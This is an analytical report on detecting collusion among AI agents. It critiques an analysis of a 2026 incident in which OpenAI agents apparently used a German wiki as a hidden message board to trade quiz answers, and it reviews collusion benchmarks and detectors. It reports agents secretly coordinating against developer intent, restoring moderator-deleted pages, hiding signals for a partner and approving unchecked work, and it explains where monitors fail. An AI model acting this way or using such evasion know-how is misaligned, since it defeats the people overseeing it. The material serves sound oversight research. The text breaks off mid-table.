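A negative control is a comparison in which influence should be impossible, so any apparent effect must come from something else. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe a study in which Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied a popular method for estimating peer effects to acne, height and headaches among school pupils, and found effects for all three. Since a friend's height can't make anyone taller, this suggested that the method was detecting similarities between friends or their surroundings.

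Suppose an investigator suspects that a message from agent A made agent B open the Archive page. The message said nothing about dates, so B's date format could serve as a negative control. If A's behaviour also seems to affect B's date format, a shared model or prompt is probably responsible. But this control would miss a shared task queue, which affects the pages that agents open but not their date formats. A useful negative control has to respond to the same hidden causes as the behaviour under investigation.

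The control can also be another agent. In a footnote, Shalizi and Thomas describe an approach by Elwert and Christakis (2008) that compares a suspected influencer with someone who is just as similar to the person supposedly influenced but could not have influenced them. For agents, the control might be an agent C with the same model, prompt, tasks and schedule as A but no channel to B. If B gives the same wrong answer as A on nine questions and as C on eight, nearly all the agreement between A and B would have occurred without any influence from A.

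Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen use two negative controls to estimate how much A really influences B. In a simple linear version, B's behaviour depends on A's earlier behaviour and on a hidden cause U. The investigator measures W, something about B that U affects but A's behaviour doesn't. W is a noisy measure of U, so adjusting for W alone removes only part of U's effect. A second control, Z, is related to U but doesn't affect W or B's behaviour. The investigator uses Z's relationships with the other variables to work out how strongly to adjust for W.

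This works only if A does not affect W through a route that the investigator overlooked, and if the controls carry enough information about everything in U. The log can't fully confirm these assumptions. If U includes a model, a prompt, a feed and a queue, one pair of simple controls is unlikely to be enough.

### When the shared cause is the means of coordination

These remedies treat a shared operator or scheduler as an innocent explanation, but an operator can script agents to act together, and agents can use a schedule to meet. In either case, a null model that holds the script or schedule fixed will hide the coordination the investigator is looking for.

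Ecologists face the same problem when they test whether competition has determined which species live together on islands. They often compare the real islands with random selections from a list of available species, but competition may already have eliminated some species from that list. The null model then partly reflects the process it is meant to exclude. *A Null Model for Null Models in Biogeography* (Colwell and Winkler, 1984) calls this the "Narcissus effect".

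Exact shuffling can't detect a plan that the whole population follows, and shuffling within one operator treats that operator's agents as the whole population. If one operator's 20 agents all leave notes for each other on the same obscure page, the overlap will look ordinary in a within-operator shuffle, although a shuffle across operators might reveal it.

If one person did run Li's four accounts, a test that held the operator fixed could make their joint activity look normal. Such a test would help assess whether the agents had adjusted to one another independently of the person's instructions, but it would be misleading about whether the accounts were part of an organised campaign to flood the forum.

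Agents can sometimes control their own schedules. Moltbook's instructions told each OpenClaw agent to add the forum to its own heartbeat file. An agent that can edit this file may also be able to choose when to wake, and two agents could agree to wake together. Waking at different times can matter too. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026), a reconstruction of the wiki incident, suggests that giving agents the same questions on staggered schedules made it possible for some to know things before others did.

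A null model is safer if it holds fixed only what was settled before the agents could interact, such as their base model, original prompt and initial schedule, because anything they could change afterwards may be part of the coordination. Investigators can also learn from running the test with and without the operator held fixed. If a link disappears when the operator is held fixed, the operator may explain it, but investigators still have to find out what the operator told the agents to do.

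If all the agents share the same model, prompt, operator, scheduler and feed, there is no unaffected group to compare them with. A central script that told each agent what to do and when could have produced everything in the log, including any messages between agents. The log alone therefore can't distinguish agents that coordinate with each other from agents that follow a common script. The investigator needs other evidence, such as the script itself or a new run in which the agents no longer share everything.

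## The 2026 wiki message board: one public log tested

On 4 September 2026, the Nightingale Collective published a log of AI agents plainly writing to each other on public wikis. Its report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on DSEwiki, a German wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Anyone can read the posts, so an investigator can run a graph test on the log and check the result against what the agents wrote. Murtuza's first test found highly significant coordination because of a coding mistake, and the corrected version found less coordination than expected by chance.

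### The posts and OpenAI's response

The agents had to look up statistics on the web and answer a timed series of questions, usually five. In one example, they had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then waited more than 43 minutes. They could search the web during the wait but didn't know what would come next. The later questions had much shorter deadlines, so it helped to learn them in advance from an agent that was further along.

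noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an article about the report, reproduces some of the posts. One agent listed the four US states that its questions had covered so far and asked others for the next one: "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here." Another warned that the session would probably end after the fifth answer. It told other agents to post that answer on the wiki before submitting it, although they had only 13 seconds to respond. A post that Murtuza quotes reads "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 is the third question.

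collusion.wiki calls this collusion because the agents gained their advantage in a way the developers had not intended. The agents were supposed to read the internet without writing to it.

The first successful edit to DSEwiki came on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, when the agents began to message each other explicitly. It stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from some edits on 1 and 2 July. Addresses associated with OpenAI had first visited the wiki on 21 June, so the company probably intervened, according to the report.

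OpenAI acknowledged the incident the day after the report appeared. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company said its agents had used wiki sites as impromptu message boards. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company classed the incident as misalignment and promised a framework for disclosing such cases, but did not say what it had known or when. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI. The company's own statement is therefore the best evidence that the developers did not intend the behaviour.

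### What the public log leaves out

Murtuza's copy of the data contains 14,591 revisions (saved edits) of 4,579 pages, and 3,103 labelled agent identities. Even the full set of 18,000 posts covers only part of what happened. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered.

The agents chose their own names, so several agents could share a name and one agent could use several names. If each process ended within an hour, as noze says, a name that appears on several days probably belongs to several agents.

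DSEwiki kept only edits of more than 64 characters, and another of the wikis kept only those of more than 100. According to collusion.wiki, this left a few deleted pages unrecoverable. Losing the short edits may matter more for fast exchanges than for long pages, because one post told agents to write only a short confirmed code after answering.

To protect privacy, the Nightingale Collective removed ordinary human traffic from the log. The only human actions it kept were the site moderators' deletions of agents' posts. An investigator therefore can't check a null model's calibration against people who used the same wiki without coordinating. A site with 20 edits in ten years would have had few such people anyway.

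The release also lacks the agents' internal reasoning, which only OpenAI has, and a usable record of what the agents read. Its events are saves, deletions, reverts and probes, and the probe events don't include a page or an agent name. An agent that copied an answer from the wiki without posting anything would leave no link.

### A test that could give only one answer

Murtuza's first test counted pairs of edits that two different agents made to the same page within a time window. It then shuffled the agents' names among the edits 2,000 times and recounted after each shuffle. The observed count was 2,286,667 and the p-value was about 0.0005, which looked like strong evidence of coordination.

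Before the first shuffle, the code had already used the real names to discard every pair in which both edits came from the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore had to be cross-agent pairs in the real log.

A page with three edits shows why this ruins the test. Suppose A made the first two edits and B made the third, all within the window. The filter removes the pair of edits by A and keeps two cross-agent pairs, the first edit with the third and the second with the third. A shuffle can move B's name to the first or second edit, but then only one of the two retained pairs is still cross-agent. The real log therefore looks more coordinated than any rearrangement of it.

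Without the filter, the page has three pairs, and two are cross-agent pairs whichever edit is assigned to B. The real log then looks completely ordinary, as it should, because the order of A and B's three edits is not evidence of anything.

The same thing happened with 2.3 million pairs. In a shuffled log, some of the retained pairs get the same name twice. With 606 equally active agents (the number in the later analysis), this would happen to about one pair in 606, or roughly 3,800 pairs. No shuffle could then match the real count, so the p-value had to be

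p = (0 + 1) / (2,000 + 1) = 1/2,001 ≈ 0.0004998.

Murtuza reports this same figure, which is the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can give. Agents that had never read each other's posts would also have produced it.

Murtuza found the error only after noticing that the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs. The error would not have been apparent from the p-value, since a real effect of any reasonable size would also have exceeded the results of all 2,000 shuffles.

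### Faults that hid behaviour

The rest of the analysis had the opposite problem, because several kinds of behaviour had a count of zero. Murtuza had written a rule for each of seven kinds. The table gives simplified versions of the rules and the share of 13,692 revisions that each rule matched after the corrections.

| Label | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A different agent made the previous edit to the page, within 24 hours | 61.90% |
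| Communication | The text contains the agents' message vocabulary | 31.6% |
| Discovery | The edit creates a page | 29.21% |
| Adaptation | The edit comes within seven days of a deletion of the page | 3.02% |
| Exploitation | The edit cites a web address, and the log records a success on that page at about the same time | 0.69% |
| Persistence | The edit recreates a page that the moderator deleted | 0.45% |
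| Probe | The edit contains words such as "test" or "error", or belongs to a probe event | 0.00% |

The first version of the code tried the rules in order and gave each revision the first label that fitted. The rule for "coordination" is very broad and came early, so most of the revisions got that label before the code reached the rules for rarer behaviour. Allowing a revision to have several labels fixed this problem.

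"Coordination" is also a misleading name for a rule that only looks at who edited the page before. The paper reports how often each pair of labels occurs together, so the coordination label can be compared with message vocabulary. Edits that create a page should be left out because they can't follow another agent's edit. Among the remaining edits, about 89% of those with message vocabulary follow another agent's edit within a day, compared with about 87% of those without it. The label therefore gives almost no information about whether an agent was sending a message, and mostly shows that the pages were busy.

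Other zeros came from faults in joining and filtering the data:

- The code removed agents with few edits before matching edits to deletions. Pages written entirely by such agents disappeared, although agents that appear once to restore a page were exactly what the persistence rule was meant to find.
- The file of events called a page "--help", while the file of revisions called it "dse/--help". None of the 5,217 deletions matched a page until Murtuza reconciled the names, after which 3,969 did.
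- The date parser guessed one format for a whole column and silently discarded dates in any other. In one test file, it lost 3 of 903 valid timestamps.
- The persistence rule searched for events of the type "recreate", which the data do not contain. A different field records the recreated pages.

None of these faults produced an error message. The label for probes is still zero after the corrections because a gap in the data makes it impossible to attach the probe events to any page or agent.

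### Eight busy pages

For the test of edits to the same page, Murtuza kept only agents with at least five edits and excluded eight hub pages, such as the front page, a test page and a list of recent changes. This left 2,647 pages and 27,162 pairs of edits made within 24 hours of each other. Including the hub pages, which were 0.3% of the pages but produced about 95% of the pairs, raised the total to 556,513. It also raised the share of pairs made by two different agents from 88.55% to 95.17%.

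One page, probably the front page, had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Those revisions would form 2.7 million pairs if they had all been made within one day.

Excluding these pages from the whole study would also have been a mistake, since the agents repeatedly vandalised the front page and the moderator restored it at least nine times. Murtuza first dropped the hub pages everywhere, then put them back for the counts of messages and other behaviour, which their volume doesn't distort in the same way. The graph test still omits the page where agents were most likely to find each other.

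### The corrected result and its ceiling

The corrected test lists the pairs without using the names, then counts how many are cross-agent. The real log had significantly fewer of these than the shuffled logs, at every minimum number of edits per agent that Murtuza tried.

| Minimum edits per agent | Pairs | Cross-agent share | Same-agent pairs (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,784 | 94.37% | 3,480 |
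| 3 | 42,362 | 91.96% | 3,410 |
| 5 | 27,162 | 88.55% | 3,110 |
| 10 | 9,306 | 78.70% | 1,980 |

The p-value in every row is 0.0009995, or 2/2,001, the smallest value a two-sided test with 2,000 shuffles can give. The result has the same direction in all four rows, but the identical p-values don't show that the evidence is equally strong in each.

Murtuza attributes the falling cross-agent share to busier agents returning to their own pages more often, but much of the fall follows arithmetically from the edit minimum. Raising the minimum from one edit per agent to five removes about 34,600 pairs, of which only about 370 are same-agent pairs, because an agent with few edits can form very few pairs with itself.

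#### Why an excess could hardly appear

The shuffled logs have a cross-agent share very close to 100%. If agent i made a share sᵢ of all the edits, a shuffle gives both edits in a pair to agent i with probability of about sᵢ². The expected share of cross-agent pairs is therefore

1 − Σ sᵢ².

For 606 equally active agents, this is 1 − 606 × (1/606)² = 1 − 1/606, or about 99.8%. Unequal activity would lower the percentage, but Murtuza describes the 606 agents as nearly equal in size.

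Of 27,162 pairs, a shuffled log would contain about 45 same-agent pairs, with a standard deviation of about 7. The real log had 3,110. For the test to show a significant excess of cross-agent pairs at the 5% level, the log could have contained no more than about 31 same-agent pairs. A single agent that edited one page nine times in a day would produce 36. The test could therefore have given a positive result only if agents almost never returned to a page on the same day, however much they cooperated.

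#### A conversation looks like working alone

Real cooperation can push the result in the wrong direction. If two agents take turns on a page and post twice each, their four edits form six pairs, of which four (67%) are cross-agent. If they post ten times each, the share falls to 53%. Ten agents that post three times each reach 93%. All of these are far below the expected 99.8%, so each exchange would count as evidence that agents kept to themselves. The share comes close to 99.8% only on a page where hardly anyone posts twice.

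Murtuza concludes that the main pattern is single agents building long pages of links in one sitting. This is plausible, and ordinary editing sessions are enough to violate the null model. People and agents tend to save a page several times while working on it, whereas the shuffle scatters those edits across unrelated pages. But the test doesn't distinguish an editing session from a conversation, and it would also count two agents with the same name as one agent editing twice.

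The paper acknowledges that a test with so many agents of similar size has limited power, and warns against reading too much into the result in either direction. Its abstract nevertheless describes a tendency towards same-agent clustering "rather than cross agent coordination". The data support the claim of same-agent clustering, but the test had almost no ability to detect coordination between agents.

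### What a better shuffle would hold fixed

The shuffle should keep editing sessions intact. Suppose A edits a page five times in ten minutes, and B makes one edit an hour later. The six edits form 15 pairs, ten of which are same-agent pairs. If the investigator merges A's edits into one session, only one pair remains, between A and B. Shuffling whole sessions between agents would then prevent how often an agent saves from dominating the result.

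The null model should also preserve when each agent was running, so it should move a name only to sessions from about the same time as the original. If agents lasted less than an hour, a 24-hour window mostly pairs agents that never ran at the same time. One agent can still help another by leaving an answer for it to find later, but a test for live exchanges would need a shorter window.

Agents with the same questions had a reason to visit the same pages even without contact, so the null model should shuffle sessions only between agents given the same sequence of questions. The release has no reliable list of which agents received which questions. An investigator would have to infer this from page titles and posts, but agents wrote some of these because they were cooperating, so the null model might include some of the cooperation being tested for.

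The investigator also needs a different statistic, such as how often the same two agents meet on several pages or how quickly an answer follows a request. Murtuza suggests the quadratic assignment procedure as a next step, but that procedure shuffles the names in a finished table of agent pairs. This leaves the total number of cross-agent pairs unchanged, so the procedure can't test that total.

Even these changes would not show whether the board as a whole came from cooperation. The release contains only agents that used the board, and shuffling within a group can't reveal a plan that the whole group follows. To test for such a plan, the investigator would need the logs of agents that had the same task but did not post on the wiki, and only OpenAI could provide them.

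#### Meeting without having communicated

In *More than Independent*, Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026) simulated a small version of the incident to measure how copies of a model find each other. The copies take the same four-question quiz, and each has private notes with two of the answers. They can all write to a wiki, but it has no search function or list of pages, so a copy can read a page only by guessing its exact title. The prompt forbids sharing answers and doesn't mention that the other participants are copies of the same model.

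The copies often guess the right title because they tend to choose the same obvious titles. For Qwen3-8B, 51% of the titles were the wording of the question. When a Qwen3-8B agent's own notes lacked an answer, it found and used another copy's answer in 21% of cases with two copies and 87% with 128. The answers were random numbers, so a copy couldn't have known them from training.

In one of these games, two copies wrote the same answer under the same title in the same step, so neither could see the other's note before writing. A third copy then read the page and used the answer. A graph of shared edits would be misleading here because it would link the two writers and leave out the reader, the only one of the three that benefited.

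Tan and colleagues have published the transcripts of all their games, including what each copy read. An investigator could run a graph test on the edits alone, then use the transcripts to check how often it identifies copies that really used each other's answers. On the real wiki, agents could find each other through search and lists of pages without guessing titles, so results from the simulation might not carry over directly.

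### What the messages add

The evidence of cooperation in the real log comes mainly from its text. Murtuza's first search for messages used ordinary words such as "send", "reply" and "contact", and found only 33 revisions. The count stayed at 33 after a correction added 3,175 more revisions, including the front page. This was suspicious because the Nightingale Collective had quoted many messages from that page.

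A sample of the posts showed the agents' own vocabulary. "Relay" appeared in 2,868 revisions, references to question rounds in 3,058, and signatures in 3,592. A new search for such terms flagged 4,320 revisions, 31.6% of the total.

Murtuza checked 132 of the flagged revisions, and every one contained at least one of the terms rated most reliable in the paper. None had been flagged only for a less reliable term such as an @ sign, which can also occur in a web address. This rules out one likely source of false positives but not all of them, because a post can contain "timer" or "confirmed" without being a message to anyone. In a better check, readers who couldn't see the flags would judge whether each post asked another agent for something or gave it information. They would also judge unflagged posts, because the first search missed thousands of revisions that the second one found.

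The figure of 4,320 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many posts used the relay's vocabulary, but not of how many exchanges succeeded. To confirm a successful exchange, an investigator would look for a request, an answer from another agent and some sign that the first agent used it. The quoted posts leave little doubt that agents were trying to exchange answers. Murtuza also mentions a case from the Nightingale report in which an agent gave up some of its own performance to help one that had fallen behind.

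Murtuza also sorted the agents into two groups by their behaviour. The larger group posted more messages, while the smaller one made many more edits and was more central in the graph. The paper describes these as different roles, but an agent gains links in this kind of graph just by editing more, so the smaller group may be more central only because it edited more.

### Pages that came back after deletion

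The data also link some edits to an earlier deletion of the same page. Murtuza could match 62 of these 67 records to a particular revision. One moderator made all the deletions, and 53 agents recreated the pages.

Each of these links joins an agent to the moderator, and the paper says they are not evidence of collusion between agents in the usual sense. It treats them as ground truth for persistence, meaning that agents restored what the moderator had removed. Even this needs some caution, because the field records only that an edit brought back a deleted page. An agent that had never seen the original might choose the same title because the question suggested it, as the copies in the simulation often did. Comparing the old text with the new would help separate the two cases. There is better evidence that at least some agents knew about the deletions. On 19 June, one noticed that the moderator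 was deleting pages in alphabetical order and created a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

Murtuza also compared the number of edits to each page in the seven days before and after a deletion. Pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits afterwards (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). Murtuza interpreted this as a sign that deletion suppressed activity.

A drop would be likely even if deletion had no effect. The moderator deleted pages that agents had written, so each page usually had at least one edit before deletion, and many would never have received another. Nearly all activity also ended on 22 June, which reduced the later counts for every page deleted in the preceding week. The tiny p-value shows only that the two periods differ. To estimate the effect of deletion, the investigator would have to compare each deleted page with one of the same age and popularity that the moderator had not yet deleted.

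### Why the addresses did not help

Murtuza could not use internet addresses to identify agents that shared infrastructure. The release has a field called ip16, apparently a shortened address, but it contains only five different values, and each belongs to a single agent.

Full addresses might not have helped much either. According to noze, 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits to DSEwiki came from addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud. If addresses were assigned independently, two randomly chosen edits would both come from Azure 97% of the time, so a shared cloud provider is almost no evidence of a link between two agents. A more precise address could still be ambiguous, because many agents can share one internet gateway and a single agent can appear under several addresses.

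OpenAI's statement establishes that the agents had the same operator. An investigator still needs records of how they differed, for example in model version, prompt, question sequence and starting time. With those records, the investigator could compare agents that shared all four with agents that shared only some, and estimate how much of the overlap their common origin explains.

### Murtuza's checklist

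Murtuza turned these mistakes into eight rules for anyone analysing similar logs:

1. Build the list of candidate pairs without using the agents' names.
2. Use a two-sided test and state the direction of the result.
3. Let one event have several labels.
4. Calculate the labels before removing inactive agents.
5. Look for hub pages, and exclude them only from analyses that they distort.
6. Have people check samples of any label based on keywords or other rough rules.
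7. Inspect matched records by eye when joining files, and specify the date format.
8. Look at every column before deciding that something can't be recovered.

These rules would have prevented the errors the paper describes, but they wouldn't have revealed the ceiling in the corrected test. To find it, an analyst should also calculate the statistic's largest and smallest possible values and the value expected from the shuffle. The formula 1 − Σ sᵢ² needs only each agent's edit count.

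Running the whole program on two simulated logs before the real one would also help. In the first, agents would act independently but save their pages several times, as real agents do. Murtuza's first test would have shown coordination in that log, and the corrected test would have shown significant same-agent clustering. In the second, pairs of agents would exchange answers on shared pages. The corrected test would probably have shown same-agent clustering there too, and the analyst would have known before opening the real data that the test could not distinguish the two logs.

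## What separates collusion from other unexplained links

The link between agents A and B can survive a null model that holds fixed their underlying model, prompt, schedule, permitted pages and everything else the investigator knows they share. Even then, it is only an unexplained excess. To call it collusion, the investigator needs evidence that information passed between the agents, that they used it for a joint result and that their developers did not intend that result.

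### Comparing suspects with ordinary accounts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, studied accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-backed influence operations. They drew a graph of how often different states' accounts interacted and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states. But the graph contained only the operations' accounts, and ordinary people who discussed the same topics might have interacted just as much.

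Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, added those people. They used 26 operations from 16 countries, along with control accounts that had posted about the same topics at the same time. To measure how suspicious it was for account i to retweet or reply to posts from another state c, they calculated

(Sᵢ꜀ / Sᵢ) · (Sᵢ꜀ / P꜀),

where Sᵢ꜀ is the number of the account's retweets or replies that went to state c, Sᵢ is its total number of retweets or replies, and P꜀ is the number of original posts by state c's accounts. An account that made 20 retweets, five of them from an operation with 50 posts, scores 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. If an account made 1,000 retweets and took five from an operation with 5,000 posts, it scores only 0.000005.

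They also measured whether accounts from different states retweeted the same posts, linked to the same sites, used the same hashtags, wrote similar text or retweeted the same sources within ten seconds. For each pair of states and each kind of behaviour, they used a rank-based test (Mann-Whitney U) to check whether the operations tended to score higher than the controls.

Without the controls, several pairs of operations seemed connected, including Qatar's with the one run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and Iran's with Cuba's. With the controls, none of the 197 tests was significant. The operations ranked higher in only nine tests, and the lowest p-value among those was 0.39. For Qatar with Egypt and the Emirates, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

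This removes the statistical support for the original claim, but it doesn't rule out that some states worked together. The test compares whole populations, so it can easily miss a small team. Suppose 20 of an operation's 1,000 accounts worked with another state and outscored all 10,000 controls, while the other 980 behaved like the controls. The result would be significant at the 5% level only about a quarter of the time, and less than 1% of the time after a Bonferroni correction for 197 tests. Pantè and colleagues also warn that choosing controls by hashtag may capture a conversation broader or narrower than the operation's.

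Operators of AI agents can create better controls than researchers can find on Twitter, because they can run isolated copies of A and B on the same tasks.

### Measuring who gained

Collusion should bring the colluders some advantage, and *Colosseum* measures this in tasks where every combination of choices has a known score. In one, agents acting for software engineers decide who takes which ticket. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its own choice while everyone else kept theirs. The framework then calculates

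coalition advantage = mean regret of the other agents − mean regret of the coalition's members.

If outsiders could have earned 5 more points on average and members only 1 more, the coalition's advantage is 4.

In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents got a private channel with no suggested use. The researchers compared each run with a matching one that had no private channel, using 19 models and ten pairs of runs per model. A judge model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The private channel raised this rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The channel also raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there was no clear gain.

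The paper also counts 11 of the 19 models as showing collusion in their actions because their coalition advantage rose by any amount. This is weak evidence, since the advantage would rise for at least 11 models about a third of the time even if the channel had no effect. When the two agents were instructed to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models. Chance alone would produce a rise in at least that many only about 1% of the time.

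The higher ratings may partly reflect ordinary teamwork. In the paper's example of unprompted collusion, one agent agrees with another on who should take which task and writes "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", but the whole team was supposed to avoid duplicates. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel, a limitation noted in the paper. A second *public* channel would have been a useful control.

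One model, GPT-4.1-mini, did gain a significant advantage in a follow-up with 50 pairs of runs (2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers chose it because its advantage had been large in the first experiment, and they call the result exploratory. The 50 pairs apparently include the original ten, which would bias the estimate upwards.

#### Plans without gains, and gains without damage

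Some agents instructed to collude made plans in their messages but then chose actions that didn't help them. *Colosseum* calls this "collusion on paper". Colluding agents built on Kimi-K2-Instruct did little better even when they could choose first and had better options available. Someone who read only their messages would conclude that they had colluded, but their results would look normal. If collusion has to gain an advantage, these agents only attempted it, but the attempt is still a good reason for an operator to intervene.

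A coalition can also benefit without visibly harming the system, so checking only total performance can miss it. In a hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually did better than the other agents, even when the hospital performed about as well as it did with honest agents.

Regret is harder to use in an investigation because *Colosseum* assumes that the auditor already knows who is in the coalition. If an investigator searches a log for the pair with the lowest regret and then calculates that pair's advantage, the result will be positive even if every agent worked alone. It would be safer to identify the pair in one set of runs and measure its advantage in another. The method also needs a task with a known best outcome, or at least a record of how honest agents perform on it.

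### Telling colluders from agents that refused

To find out how often a detector is wrong, researchers need groups of agents whose instructions they know. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark built for this purpose. In its basic task, four agents form a committee, and in half of the runs two of them have secret instructions to push through a particular decision.

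The HELIOS detection framework uses the models' internal activity instead of an interaction graph. It trains a probe on that activity to distinguish colluders from honest agents, then combines the four agents' scores. One method takes the highest score, and another subtracts the average of the two lowest from the average of the two highest.

On the basic task, the probes had an AUC of 1.00 for all four models tested. In a blackjack game where one agent counted cards and hid the count in its table talk for a partner to decode, the best method for each model had an AUC of at least 0.99. A third set of tasks, which included stock manipulation and sabotaged code reviews, was harder, and the best method caught only 38% of the colluding groups at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

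Even that 1% is uncertain, because the tests included so few honest runs. The blackjack game had 20, and a detector that raised no false alarms in 20 honest runs could still have a false-alarm rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence).

#### Adding honest look-alikes

In NARCBench, every colluder has instructions to collude and no honest agent does, so a probe can score well by detecting the instructions, whatever the agent decides to do. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman ran 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 comparison groups on committee tasks. In 300 of the comparison groups, some agents received the same instructions and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. In another 600, agents used a private channel to coordinate honestly. In others, agents openly preferred the colluders' option or faced open pressure to choose it because of its cost.

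The study compared three probes. One followed Rose and colleagues' method, another included the comparison groups in its training data, and the third was trained on data from agents that had all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude.

| | Original recipe | Trained with comparison groups | Trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 45% |
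| AUC, colluders against refusers | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instructions removed | – | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The probe trained with the original recipe couldn't tell colluders from refusers at all. Training with the comparison groups seemed to solve the problem, but most of the improvement disappeared when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages from the text the model was processing. The probe trained with the comparison groups also flagged 59% of the groups that were told to collude but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target. The removal test is imperfect because it gives the probe inputs unlike its training data. But the probe trained on free choices kept more of its accuracy, so the unfamiliar inputs don't explain the whole drop.

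Another detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose internal state differs from that of normal agents. In Mohsin and Rahman's reimplementation, it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers, 76% of honest coordinators and 19% of ordinary agents.

A graph of private messages would have the same weakness. Colluders, refusers and honest coordinators all write to their partners on a private channel, so all of them would have links. Of the refusers' 706 private replies, 681 were refusals, but a link doesn't distinguish a refusal from an agreement. Investigators should run a graph test on groups that had permission to coordinate and on agents that turned down an invitation to collude before trusting it. If the links in these comparison cases pass the test as often as the colluders' links do, the test detects only contact.

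The false-alarm rate also depends on which honest groups are in the test. A rate of 1% allows 19 false alarms among the 1,900 comparison groups. If all 19 were among the 600 honest coordinators, the rate for those groups would be 3.2%. This is plausible for the probe trained on free choices, because honest coordinators caused its worst false alarms. An operator whose agents mostly work in teams could therefore see about three times as many false alarms as they would expect from a 1% rate.

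#### When the result gives the answer away

Mohsin and Rahman also showed that an outcome can easily inflate a detector's score. NARCBench scores its committees after they vote, and it defines a successful colluding group as one whose colluders voted for the target. A rule that flagged any group with a vote for the target had an AUC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. An investigator would make a similar mistake by selecting pairs of agents with suspiciously good results and then citing those results as confirmation.

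Public messages often reveal too little to substitute for the outcome as evidence of collusion. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The wiki agents were unusually easy to catch because they posted their requests for answers where anyone could read them.

#### Collusion that nobody asked for

Detectors trained on instructed colluders may not recognise agents that start colluding on their own. Rose and colleagues tested their detectors on pairs of agents that review each other's work, in an environment designed by Shi and colleagues. A bug stops the agents from sending enough text for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway. The researchers counted this as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds. Three of their five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUC of 0.73.

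A judge model found that the agents' explanations mentioned colluding in only two of the 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged the work badly. If so, many of the 229 labels are wrong, and the low scores are weak evidence about the detectors. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released, and it also performed at chance. But a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.89, because those agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two results may differ because the studies used different episodes and different parts of the transcripts.

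### Two detectors that do use graphs

In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label each message as support, questioning or information, and then draw a graph of who supports or questions whom. They look for three patterns, including "false consensus", in which a few agents keep endorsing one another and question anyone who disagrees.

GroupGuard compares agents with the rest of their group and with fixed thresholds instead of a randomised log. One of its conditions for detecting a coordinated attack on an agent is that the agent receives more questioning than the mean plus k standard deviations. The main experiments had five agents. Among five numbers, none can be more than two standard deviations above the mean, so with k set to 2 or more the rule could never detect an attack, even if all the questioning was aimed at one agent.

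Honest agents can also produce the false-consensus pattern. If two agents know the right answer and three don't, the two will support each other and question the rest. A null model would need to account for who was right, perhaps by comparing the pair with other agents that gave equally good answers.

The graph alone detected false consensus with 63.4% accuracy. Two of the five agents were attackers, so if accuracy means the share of agents classified correctly, calling every agent honest would score 60%. Tao and colleagues raised the accuracy to 83.2% by also giving suspects multiple-choice questions meant to tempt attackers into revealing themselves. Most of the useful evidence therefore came from the questions. Accuracy combines missed attackers with false accusations, so the improvement doesn't show how many innocent agents the system would isolate.

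*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) builds its graph from the agents' hidden states, the numbers a model computes internally. It weights each link by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. It then uses an eigenvector of the graph to divide the agents into two groups with weak links between them.

The comparison case is a set of agents that learned separately to behave alike. Agents in the same group made nearly identical choices, but the graph showed no coalition when they received independent inputs. This is an advantage over an overlap graph, which would link these agents because they behave alike.

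That result depends on the independent inputs. Two agents that read the same feed could have related hidden states without any contact, and according to the paper, the graph responds to "shared local contingencies" as well as to common partners. Pairing A's states from one run with B's states from another run with the same inputs could provide a chance baseline. Any remaining mutual information would come from the inputs or the models, because the paired agents would never have interacted. A baseline is also necessary because an algorithm can split almost any graph in two, whether or not the agents form a coalition.

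### Changing the system and watching the link

Rose and colleagues begin with a strict definition of collusion, under which an agent colludes only if removing a communication it received would have stopped its harmful action. They then drop this condition, because researchers can't always rerun events without the message. The strict definition would also miss some obvious cases, such as when two partners send an agent the same instruction and removing only one of the messages wouldn't stop the action. Closing the whole channel avoids this problem.

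Suppose agents A and B keep opening the same rarely visited page on the same jobs. An investigator can close the channel between them, start B six hours later, or replace B with a fresh copy that has the same model and prompt but no memory of earlier jobs. Each explanation for the link predicts a different set of results across these tests.

| Explanation for the overlap | Close the channel | Start B later | Replace B with a fresh copy |
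|---|---|---|---|
| B follows A's messages | Falls | Persists if messages wait for B | Persists if the copy reads them |
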